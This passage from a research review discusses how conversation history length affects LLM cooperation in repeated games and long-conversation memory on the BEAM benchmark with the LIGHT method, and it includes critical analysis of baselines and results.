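All five models cooperated most with the long invented record, more than with two real rounds alone. So a long input is not harmful in itself, and one full of cooperation helps. The effect faded quickly as real rounds returned. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, cooperation was back down to 10.6% for Gemma-3-12B and 11.6% for Llama-4-Scout.

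The invented rounds are false, so using them tests the cause but is not a remedy. The real record accurately showed that the players had defected, and its long list of defections seems to have kept both of them defecting, although mutual cooperation earned 10 points a round and mutual defection only about 4.

Forgetting helps here because both players forget. When Liu and colleagues paired a Llama-4-Scout that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the first cooperated in 32% of rounds and the second in 4%, so the first was often exploited. A short memory also makes it hard to judge an unfamiliar partner. Someone who defects at random in 30% of rounds will show no defection in two rounds 49% of the time, whereas 80 rounds give the rate to within about 5 percentage points. The rock-paper-scissors task in LEAPS rewards this kind of estimate.

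Other changes also restored cooperation without shortening the record. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game when it gave its move without reasoning first, but in only 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned. Reasoning hurt its cooperation most in this game. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on explanations, all from one game, that looked ahead to future rounds. Its cooperation with 80 rounds in view rose to at least 96% in all four games. However, 98% of those explanations ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

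### Conversations too long to read

Some histories are too long for a model to read in full. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark unrelated to the lesson-scoring system of the same name. It has 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, written by language models, and 2,000 questions that test ten abilities, such as recalling a fact, ordering events and declining to answer when the evidence is missing.

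The paper's own method, LIGHT, gives the model original turns found by search, the most recent turns, and notes that a model keeps about the whole conversation. Whenever the notes exceed 30,000 tokens, another model compresses them to 15,000. A further step removes notes irrelevant to the question.

Tavakoli and colleagues report that LIGHT's average gains over the strongest baseline ranged from 3.5% to 12.69%, depending on the model. These are relative gains on low scores. LIGHT's absolute lead over the better baseline was never more than about 4 points out of 100. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the shortest and longest conversations.

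| | Conversation, 100K | Retrieval, 100K | LIGHT, 100K | Latest part only, 10M | Retrieval, 10M | LIGHT, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.280 | 0.269 | 0.311 | 0.133 | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.240 | 0.323 | 0.358 | 0.104 | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 | 0.122 | 0.216 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.345 | 0.109 | 0.218 | 0.226 |

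Both baselines have weaknesses. At 10 million tokens, no model could take in the whole conversation, so the full-conversation baseline included only the latest part that fit. Beating it shows only that some old material is better than none. Qwen2.5-32B read at most 128,000 tokens, whatever the conversation's length. The retrieval baseline received just five exchanges. LIGHT improved by 6% to 11% when its search returned 15 exchanges instead of five, so retrieving more exchanges might have closed much of the gap between the retrieval baseline and LIGHT.

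The 100,000-token conversations are a fairer test of the full history, because all four models could read them whole. LIGHT did best there, but much of the full conversation's disadvantage came from one ability, correctly declining to answer. Llama-4-Maverick did this in 20% of the relevant cases with the whole conversation and in 80% with retrieval, which accounts for about 6 of the 8 points between its average scores with the two methods. It recalled single facts better with the whole conversation than with retrieval (0.51 against 0.39) and about as well as with LIGHT (0.52). At 500,000 tokens, it recalled them better with the whole conversation than with either.

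LIGHT also keeps the original turns and searches them, so it does not replace the history with a summary. At 100,000 tokens, removing the search did not change its scores. At 10 million, removing the search lowered its scores by 8.5%, and removing the notes lowered them by 3.7%.

### How far the explanation holds

CDR-Stream fits the explanation best. A state S can replace the history H without loss, for a given question q, when it contains as much information about the answer Y:

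I(Y; S | q) = I(Y; H | q)

Şenol's ledger meets this condition because every question, from simple sums to what-if calculations, depends only on current quantities. It would fail on a question such as how often warehouse B ran low after a transfer, because it may show 40 crates today but has no record of past shortages. The same user could easily ask both kinds of question, and a company that had deleted the dialogue could answer only those about current quantities.

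In the games and the search tasks, accurate records of past defections and search results misled the models. HillSearch also shows that a model can move past its early attempts without losing any data, so this case supports rearranging a history more than deleting it. In the experiments on earlier replies, the harmful text was the model's own, and the user's messages stayed intact.

BEAM fits less well because its questions are too varied for anyone to specify in advance a small state that would answer them. LIGHT's gains probably come from covering more of the conversation than the context window or a search that retrieves five exchanges can. The summary in OmniBehavior had the same advantage.

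None of the five studies tests the other half of the explanation, that a shortened history hurts when the answer is a rate or condition it doesn't store. The closest evidence is that programming performance fell when Li and colleagues removed earlier replies, and that the memory in MemFail dropped the threshold for Thorne's hobby. CDR-Stream could test this directly. Its solver already has every event, so it could also compute the answers to questions about frequencies and conditions. Models could then answer those questions from the current ledger, from the full dialogue, and from a table of past events that a program can count.
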